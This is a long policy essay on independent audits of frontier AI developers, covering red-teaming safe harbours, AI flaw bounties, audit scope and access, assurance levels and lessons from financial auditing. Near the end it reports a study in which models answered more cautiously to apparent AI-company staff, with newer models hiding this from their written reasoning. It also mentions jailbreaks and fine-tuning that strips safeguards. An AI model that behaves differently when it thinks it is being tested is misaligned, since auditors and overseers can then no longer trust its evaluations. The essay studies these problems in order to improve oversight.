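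Governments then turned the custom into policy. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that US civilian agencies and federal technology contractors must now have disclosure policies, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a disclosure process. It also cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' release of fixes.

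This history is good evidence that software companies can get used to outside scrutiny and even come to value it, but weaker evidence that they will volunteer for audits. The change took about three decades, and researchers could force companies to act because they could find flaws without the companies' help. An auditor who needs to read internal documents lacks that leverage. Bounty hunters also choose their own targets and see only what an outsider can reach, so a company with a generous bounty may still make its release decisions badly.

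### What penetration tests and SOC 2 reports check

Software companies already give some outsiders much more access than bounty hunters get. Penetration testers sign a contract that lists which systems they may attack, when they may do so, and which methods they must avoid. The contract also authorizes attacks that would otherwise be illegal. The testers give their report to the client, and the client's customers usually see a summary at most.

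A SOC 2 report is broader but less detailed. An accounting firm examines how a service company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and lists its controls, which are routines such as closing a departing employee's account within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether staff followed them over a period, typically three months to a year. They might pick 25 former employees, compare the date each one left with the date their account was closed, and list any account that stayed open too long.

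OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 Type 2 reports, so they already let outside accountants look through sensitive records. But a SOC 2 examination covers the service and the customer's data, so a developer could get a clean report while selling a model that would help a terrorist.

SOC 2 audits became common in the software business because corporate customers asked for them before they would sign contracts, not because of any general law. Buyers therefore created a market for this kind of audit, though the audits mainly protect the buyers' own data.

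### A safe harbour for AI researchers

In 2024, people who tested AI models without an invitation were in roughly the same position as security researchers twenty years earlier. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. A suspended researcher could lose money and, more seriously, access to a tool needed for other work.

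Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers responded by choosing less sensitive subjects or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence came from informal conversations among people who did such research. They acknowledged that it left out anyone too worried to start, so it could easily understate the problem.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises, called safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would not sue good-faith researchers under computer fraud or copyright laws, and would waive the terms of service that forbade their research. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts, would restore any it suspended by mistake, and would offer an open appeal. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers so that the company did not choose who examined its systems.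 In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for the agreed period, and leave other people's data alone.

Criminals might pretend to be researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would get no protection. For the same reason, the proposal opposes letting the company alone judge good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. Even so, a company's promise of protection cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing criminal charges.

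Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the proposal, reported that none of the seven leading developers surveyed gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. After seeing a draft of the paper, and before it appeared, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the wording remained ambiguous.

Permission to test is of limited use if nobody receives the results. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others discussed the disclosure of flaws in general-purpose AI, including safety problems as well as security holes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended standard report forms and a coordination centre, where a company such as Meta could subscribe to every report about one of its models.

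Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues then compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. They found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, even though a single jailbreak may work on several companies' models. They concluded that AI reporting was "decades behind" software security. Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required answers that people can send to many organisations at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

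### What companies have adopted since 2024

Companies have since given outsiders more ways to report flaws, mostly those that resemble ordinary software bugs. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors, many of them not frontier developers, and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the relevant policies that dealt with AI, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. Most of the public incidents the researchers examined concerned harmful content, so companies were often asking for reports of other kinds of problems.

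In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim. This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne named no adopters in the announcement, and its *Safe Harbor* guide lets each company decide whether to adopt the safe harbour.

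Two months later OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety faults. Its older security bounty had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new programme pays for faults such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope. For other flaws that could hurt users, OpenAI may pay if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning that somebody can write a patch. This requirement is understandable in a bounty, but it excludes faults that a company does not know how to fix, which may be the ones the public most needs to hear about.

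OpenAI investigates some jailbreaks in private. It runs a separate bounty for biological risks, and participants must sign a confidentiality agreement. It also hand-picks a wider network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reported. Confidentiality makes sense for a recipe that could help make a pathogen, but if it also covers the fact that testers found such a recipe, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account.

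### Trade secrets and model weights

Industry groups objected to audits more openly once Congress considered requiring them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which government-licensed auditors would examine frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology trade association, welcomed the draft but warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk.

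Companies already accept this kind of risk when they see a benefit. As Brundage and colleagues point out, companies show sensitive information to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential acquirers. For AI, they suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most delicate material at the developer's office under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share at all. Not everyone who dislikes heavy regulation shares NetChoice's view. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) supported the draft's licensed auditors in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*.

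The reply is more persuasive about documents than about people. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in auditors working for several developers, because they can spread good practice from one to another, but a developer may see this as a threat. An auditor who learns a clever training method will still know it when visiting a rival, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Auditors would need a clear rule about what they may pass on, and probably a waiting period before they could take a job with a competitor.

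Companies also worry about the security of model weights, because each additional person with access is someone an attacker could bribe or hack. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants outside assessors to get only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it.

An auditor seldom needs a copy of a model's weights. Interviews, access logs and meeting minutes don't contain them. If a test requires access to a model's internals, the auditor can send the test to the developer, run it on the developer's computers under supervision, and take away only the results. The audit then doesn't increase the number of people who can copy the weights. The auditor's notes may be the greater danger, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. Requiring good security from auditors is therefore reasonable, though it will be expensive for the small non-profits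 that do much of this work.

### Delay

A developer can lose customers if a review delays a release, especially if a rival launches first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Auditing every update would be impractical for a company that changes its product weekly.

Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and security, at regular intervals. They would return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. Much of the work would be finished before a new model was ready. A developer could also admit auditors during training, which makes sense anyway because agents have caused harm in tests before release.

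Audits would still cause some delay. If an auditor finds a week before launch that a safeguard doesn't work, the launch should wait, and an audit process that never delays a launch is probably not very thorough. Companies have a fairer objection to false alarms. Tests of AI are still immature, so an auditor may sometimes hold up a safe model on poor evidence. Developers should be able to contest such findings quickly.

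### Findings that can be used in court

Lawyers often object to audits more strongly than engineers do. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A written finding that a safeguard was weak may have neither protection, in which case the other side's lawyers could obtain it and use it in court.

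Cybersecurity offers a discouraging precedent. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that efforts to keep information out of court could seriously weaken a company's ability to learn from an attack and prevent the next one. Lawyers told the researchers about trying to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels, according to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. The Stack adds that lawyers often told investigators to leave out language about best practice. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* quotes one law firm's advice to consider having no investigative report at all.

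The lawyers' fear is well founded. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites a 2021 case in which a federal court refused to protect a report on a cyberattack against the law firm Clark Hill, because it found that the firm had really wanted the investigators' cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Penetration tests and risk assessments done before an attack may be no safer, since they can be part of how a company normally manages its technology. An AI audit written for the public would be even harder to describe as private legal advice.

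Being able to use a good audit report as a legal defence reassures only companies that expect a good report. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours for auditors while ensuring that victims can still hold someone responsible. One possible compromise would be to keep an auditor's recommendations out of court for a limited time while the company acts on them, but let both sides use the underlying facts. Too much protection would shield a company that read an auditor's warning and ignored it.

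Compulsory audits do more than voluntary ones to answer the objection that a report could be used as evidence against the developer. A developer that volunteers creates such evidence when its rivals do not. If every large developer must have a report, none is at a disadvantage for having one, and its lawyers can no longer advise against putting findings in writing. They can still dispute the wording, so the auditor needs the final say on it.

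### Costs that favour large companies

An audit has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. Large companies might therefore welcome a rule that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

Limiting audits to the largest developers removes most of this problem. The Great American AI Act draft defines a separate category of "large frontier developer", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits twice a year, and none of them is a struggling start-up. Brundage and colleagues also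 recommend a less demanding audit for frontier developers in general than for those closest to the state of the art.

However, a threshold based on size could miss a small company that builds a very dangerous model, and one based on capability could include a company with little money. Subsidising that company's audit would be better than waiving it, because the harm a model can do does not depend on its maker's revenue. More companies could also have to pay for audits if large customers began to demand them from every supplier, including firms that only build products on someone else's model.

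### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessors can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, since the company's staff know its systems far better. Assessors can check the developer's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks, for example in biology. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability, an assessor might rerun the tests behind that finding. The Forum says that such checks often reveal small but important problems, like a scoring error or a result that changes when someone rewords the question.

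The Forum is right on the main point, and Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should add to internal work. An auditor who visits for a few weeks cannot do a safety team's daily work, and a company that dismissed its safety team because it had an auditor would be more dangerous.

They differ over who decides what the outsider does. The Forum's report describes assessments that developers may arrange "where appropriate", with timing and depth that suit the model and the risk, and it explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance. The Forum published the report in August 2025. A month earlier, the EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI had kept a requirement for independent external evaluation that drafters had discussed removing, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

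The Forum's approach can work well for a narrow question, such as whether a biology test measures what it should, but it works badly when an auditor is looking for something the developer has left out. If the developer decides in advance which information is necessary, the auditor may never learn that an omitted document exists.

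## How an audit is carried out: criteria, access and confidence

The auditor and the company first agree on what the audit will cover and the criteria for judging it. The auditor needs to settle these before reading any documents in order to find what the company has left out. The company then gives access, the auditor gathers and tests evidence, and the company gets a chance to correct factual errors. Finally, the auditor writes a report and states when its conclusion will expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process of roughly this kind so that readers can compare audits of different companies.

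This section uses an invented developer, Tarn, to illustrate each step. Tarn claims in its safety framework that "No model we deploy gives meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon." Tarn sells a chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Its own researchers use the same model without the filter, and a drug company has a customised copy.

### Agreeing the scope

Tarn would probably like the auditor to examine only the chatbot, its best-known and safest product. An accurate finding that the chatbot refuses dangerous requests might then lead readers to conclude wrongly that Tarn has the risk under control. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging a whole company by one part of it.

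An audit's findings about one system may not apply to the developer's other systems, or to the same model in a different setting. A developer runs many versions of a model at once, and the one on public sale may be the best behaved. The audited version may also differ from the one customers use, because a developer can adjust a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do harm as part of an agent that works through many steps. And a developer may guard its public product well but leave the weights exposed on a research server.

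For these reasons, the scope should be the whole organisation. At Tarn, that means all three versions of the model, the computers they run on, and the people who decide what to release. The internal version needs particular attention because an employee could misuse it and no customer would ever see the result. It is unclear whether "deploy" in Tarn's claim covers internal use, so the auditor should ask Tarn to clarify this in writing.

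An auditor who tries to examine everything in six weeks will examine most of it badly. Brundage and colleagues accept that one audit may concentrate on one area, as long as the report relates its conclusion to the whole company and lists what the auditor excluded. They also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope during the audit, because some problems appear only after work begins. Companies will understandably resist an open-ended commitment, so the contract needs a quick way to settle disputes over scope.

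### Compliance and adequacy

Next, the auditor must decide what would make Tarn's claim false. "Meaningful help" could mean a complete set of instructions, or anything a student couldn't find in a library.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest turning each commitment into controls, which are specific routines that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their example, a company wants a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) to stay accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

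This method suits a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company followed its own policy or the law. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether the policy would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. Tarn can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy audit on the same evidence:

| Tarn's policy | Compliance audit | Adequacy audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model for biological risk before release | Pass: staff ran the test each time | Fail: the multiple-choice test measures textbook knowledge, not practical help |
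| Managers "may consider" a delay if the risk is severe | Pass: any decision fits these words | Fail: no test result obliges anyone to delay |
| Filter dangerous requests to the chatbot | Pass: the filter was on | Fail: two other versions have no filter |

Companies' current safety policies leave room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including pausing development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power.

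The comparison is a little harsh, since those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored only 54%, so the field's youth explains only part of the problem. The scores also measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

Compliance audits could weaken policies, because a failed audit gives a company's lawyers a reason to soften the wording. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments already appeared to have weakened without clear justification.

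An adequacy audit avoids this problem but needs an outside standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed one exists. Without one, if Tarn's auditor considers the biology test inadequate, Tarn can find another expert who disagrees. Compliance audits are therefore easier to do now, and they still catch companies that ignore their own rules, but an insurer should not conclude from Tarn's compliance with its framework that Tarn is safe.

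In any kind of audit, the auditor should write down the questions, the measures and the threshold for failure before seeing any results. Scientists call this pre-registration. If Tarn's auditor sets the limit at one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts and then finds three, neither side can decide afterwards that the real limit was five.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, an auditor can put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and also lets the auditor train the model further.

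*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that questions and answers alone can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. Suppose the auditor sends Tarn's chatbot 200 dangerous requests and gets no useful answer. The chatbot might still fail 1.5% of the time, because at that rate it would pass all 200 tests about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Someone who made 100 attempts would then have a 78% chance of at least one success. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the same calculation gives a failure rate of up to 0.1%, which lowers the chance of a success in 100 attempts to about 10%. These figures assume that real attackers make the same sorts of requests as the auditor, but a determined attacker will look for ones that nobody has tried.

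An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to make the model fail. Some of the resulting requests look like nonsense, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or has only learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. For Tarn, this further training would show what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

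White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If the auditor cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The techniques for reading activations are still immature, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so white-box access gives an auditor more methods to try but doesn't guarantee an answer.

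*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any model, show how the system would behave in practice, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Casper and colleagues also consider these tests useful, so the two positions are compatible. If Tarn's claim covered only the chatbot, black-box tests of the exact product would be the most direct evidence. They would reveal much less about a stolen copy that a thief had retrained. A sensible intermediate step is black-box access to a version without the filter or the training to refuse, which lets the auditor see more of what the model can do.

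Access also includes information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels that combine these with access to the model. It suggests black-box access and minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access and comprehensive information for the largest advances. Definitions like these could be useful because the EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means.

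Time may be the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with more time can fix faulty tests and repeat those with surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Three days of white-box access could easily be less useful than two months of black-box access.

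### Documents, people and computing records

No test of Tarn's model would reveal that a manager had overruled a worried biologist. The auditor would need the release checklist, emails and interviews. The checklist might show a completed biology test, the emails might show that someone lowered the pass mark the night before, and the interviews might show that nobody on the team ever expected the test to stop a launch.

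Each source has weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues point out that organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to govern itself, which may differ from what its staff do. Employees who know that a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. In interviews, they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about their confidentiality agreements, or would gain from a successful launch. Private interviews, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers help. Interviewers also need to understand the jobs they are asking about. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team's expertise should match the developer's role for role, because otherwise some roles will go unexamined.

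Computing records can reveal projects that nobody mentioned. Suppose Tarn has 10,000 AI chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 might be idle time and repairs, or 1,000 chips training an undisclosed model for 29 days. The auditor can then ask for maintenance logs and electricity records. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors to take a company's word about computing in less demanding audits.

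Developers' worries about secrecy have some basis. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies negotiating a merger protect their secrets with clean rooms and clean teams. A clean room is a closed-off place or computer system for examining sensitive material. Members of a clean team may see the material but take no part in decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest.

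At Tarn, two of the auditor's biologists could read the most dangerous test results in a clean room and pass only their conclusions to the rest of the team. For white-box tests, Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. Secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test from the developer would be better. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems not in commercial use.

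The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because if Tarn saw them, it could train the model to answer them well without making it any safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. An auditor can also plant distinctive text among the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them.

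### Testing the evidence, correcting errors and reporting

The auditor now has to decide whether the evidence supports Tarn's claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to check a developer's own work. An assessor can rerun a test, examine whether it measures the right thing, or follow the whole argument from the results to the decision to release. Each check can miss faults that another would catch. Rerunning Tarn's multiple-choice test might reproduce the score without revealing that the questions were too easy, and a reviewer who only read the questions might miss a scoring error.

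If Tarn refuses without good reason to let the auditor see the drug company's copy, the auditor should count the refusal against Tarn. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to withhold whatever looked bad.

Tarn then sees a draft. Suppose it says that Tarn launched a model on 3 March, two days before the biology test ended. Tarn produces records showing that the test ended on 27 February and the results were filed on 5 March, so the auditor corrects the date. Tarn also objects to the finding that the test measures textbook knowledge. Because this is a matter of judgement, the auditor keeps the finding and includes Tarn's objection with a reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording such exchanges so that readers can see what the company disputed, and sending unresolved disagreements to arbitration.

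The final report adds a level of confidence and recommendations to the findings. Tarn's might state:

"We sent 3,000 dangerous requests to version 4.2 of the chatbot, with its filter on, and received no meaningful help. Without the filter, the model gave meaningful help. Tarn's researchers use it without the filter, so Tarn's claim is false for the company as a whole."

The board should get the full report and the public a shorter version. Companies and their critics disagree about who should decide what to remove. Under Dario Amodei's proposal for outside teams at Anthropic, the evaluators could publish their findings, but the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. It could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving a right to redact has already lost "in terms of safety".

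That goes too far for a subject like biological weapons, where some details should stay secret. But an AI company could call almost anything it does "proprietary". Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that the public summary is fair, so the company would at least not be the only judge of that.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about Tarn with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

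| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can catch | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some next-word probabilities, a few documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Already |
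| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, records of incidents and computing, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, any record or relevant employee, extensive monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
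| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams with full access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That no wholly new method of evasion or unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography exists | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might test Tarn's chatbot for three weeks and accept Tarn's description of the drug company's copy. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of Tarn's own tests, remove the filter, and check that the audited model was the one customers used. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch Tarn train and release new models over several years. AAL-4 is for cases where readers think the company, or even its government, would cheat if it could. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits to verify an agreement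 on AI safety.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards were terrible. A buyer who sees "AAL-1" on a website could easily mistake it for a mark of approval, although Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not consider the work done at that level enough to count as an audit.

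The expected dates for the grades were also optimistic guesses. Those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments starting soon. AAL-2 depended on better protection for trade secrets and on standard methods. In September 2026, after the expected date for AAL-2 had passed, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The grades are still useful because an auditor who uses them has to disclose how much of a report depends on the company's word.

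### Whether the science is mature enough

Tests of AI are so unreliable that critics can reasonably ask whether audits are worth doing yet. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, often measures something other than what people want to know. The Frontier Model Forum cites hacking exercises that may measure skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack real systems. Even a benchmark whose questions have not leaked becomes less useful once all the leading models score near the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them.

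Low scores can also mislead, because a model may do badly when the tester asks in the wrong way. Testers therefore try different instructions and tools to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If Tarn's auditor does this poorly, the report will make the model look safer than it is.

Governments have begun to write guidance on these problems. One example is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published on behalf of nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to define exactly what they want to measure, inspect the questions by hand where possible, and check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The advice is sensible but covers only tests that a computer can score. It leaves out the tests that matter most for Tarn's claim: attempts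 to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written-out reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones did not, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

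Chiodo recommends examining how models behave when they do not expect scrutiny. Tarn's auditor could look at a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. Steinhardt objects that this doesn't let anyone anticipate problems before they happen. He is right that it can't replace testing before release, but the auditor could still compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests. White-box access may also help if it lets auditors look in the activations for signs that a model has recognised a test.

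Developers use the same immature science to decide what to release, so its weakness is as much a reason to distrust those decisions as to oppose audits. Much of an audit also doesn't depend on this science. An auditor can establish whether Tarn ran its biology test on time, whether someone changed the pass mark, and which employees can use the unfiltered model, even if nobody knows how to measure biological risk well.

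The objection is much stronger against adequacy audits. If the tests cannot show how dangerous a model is, the auditor should say that it cannot conclude the risk is acceptably low. A company may not want to pay for that answer, but a confident report based on poor tests would be worse than no report, because people might rely on it.

### When a finding expires

Tarn might change its chatbot a week after the auditor finishes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to expire automatically when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. Tarn's report might apply only to version 4.2 with its current filter and no access to outside tools, and only for six months.

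If Tarn then connects the chatbot to a search engine, a new review should begin, because the chatbot can now find information it never learned in training. A serious incident or a major training run would also trigger a new review. Between reviews, software could send the chatbot a fixed set of test requests every day and alert the auditor if the answers changed. Tarn's management and safety culture would be reviewed once or twice a year.

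Continuous monitoring makes it possible to audit a product that changes every week. However, the software detects only the changes that somebody thought to look for, and a permanent connection between the auditor and the developer gives attackers another way in. Monitoring can also produce so many alerts that people stop reading them.

The auditor and the company must also agree on which changes are large enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this yet. Suppose a change triggers a review if it raises the filter's failure rate by more than 10%. If weekly updates each raise the rate by 5%, none will trigger a review, yet after 26 weeks the filter will fail more than three times as often as it did in the audit. The monitoring software should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined. In this example, that comparison would trigger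 a review in the second week.

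## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor: lessons from finance

Tarn's auditor could follow every step of a good audit and still soften the report, because Tarn pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Financial auditors have worked under this arrangement for generations. Investors worldwide depend on them, and their worst failures have prompted reforms that AI companies and legislators can learn from.

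### How a financial audit works

A company's managers write its accounts, which set out what it owns, what it owes and what it earned. Managers must follow common accounting standards, mainly GAAP in the United States and IFRS in Europe and many other places. The standards determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. If a customer pays €1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription, a company that closes its books in December may count only €300, for the three months it has delivered. Without this rule, one company could honestly report €1,200 and another €300 for the same sale.

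The auditor decides how large an error must be to matter to a reader of the accounts, often around 5% of pre-tax profit, and plans the work to find errors of at least that size. The company gives the auditor access to its confidential books. The auditor checks samples of invoices, watches staff count the stock, and writes directly to banks and customers to confirm the company's figures for what the banks hold and the customers owe.

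At the end of the audit, the auditor signs an opinion. A clean or "unqualified" opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture in all important respects. The auditor can also qualify the opinion by naming an exception, declare the accounts misleading, or decline to give an opinion. Lenders may refuse a company that cannot get a clean opinion, so a threat to withhold one is serious.

Regulators can fine or ban an auditor who carelessly signs an opinion, and the company or its investors may be able to sue for negligence, though countries differ greatly in who can sue and how much they can recover. Outsiders therefore have three reasons to rely on the opinion: the auditor applied known rules, saw records that outsiders cannot see, and has something to lose by being wrong.

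### Why it matters that the client pays

In the auditee-pays model, the auditor's customer is the company being audited, but the people who need an honest report are outsiders. Suppose an audit firm expects to earn €2 million a year from a client for ten more years, and a critical opinion would lose the client. Being strict would then lose the firm €20 million. If signing bad accounts carries a 5% chance of a €100 million penalty, the expected cost of being lenient is only €5 million. The penalty would have to exceed €400 million for the firm to be financially better off being strict.

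Most auditors don't make this calculation, and many would refuse to sign false accounts at any price. But a doubtful item can usually be read in more than one way, and an auditor who has worked with a client for years can sincerely come to prefer the client's reading. The pressure is also greater on a partner than on the firm, because one large client may make up most of the partner's work.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

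Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in separate entities. American accounting practice at the time let a company leave such an entity off its books if, among other conditions, an independent investor put in at least 3% of the capital and that money was at risk. Enron's side had secretly backed part of the supposedly independent money in one entity, Chewco, so Chewco's debts belonged in Enron's accounts.

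Enron also used entities called Raptors to insure itself against falls in the value of its investments. If an investment lost $100 million, a Raptor owed Enron $100 million and Enron reported no loss. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so outsiders bore little of the risk. When the shares and the investments fell together, the insurance was worthless. In November 2001 Enron cut nearly $600 million from the profits it had reported for 1997 to 2000.

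Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had plenty of access. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also charged $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and a related group of transactions, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped to make. In February 2001, senior partners at Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

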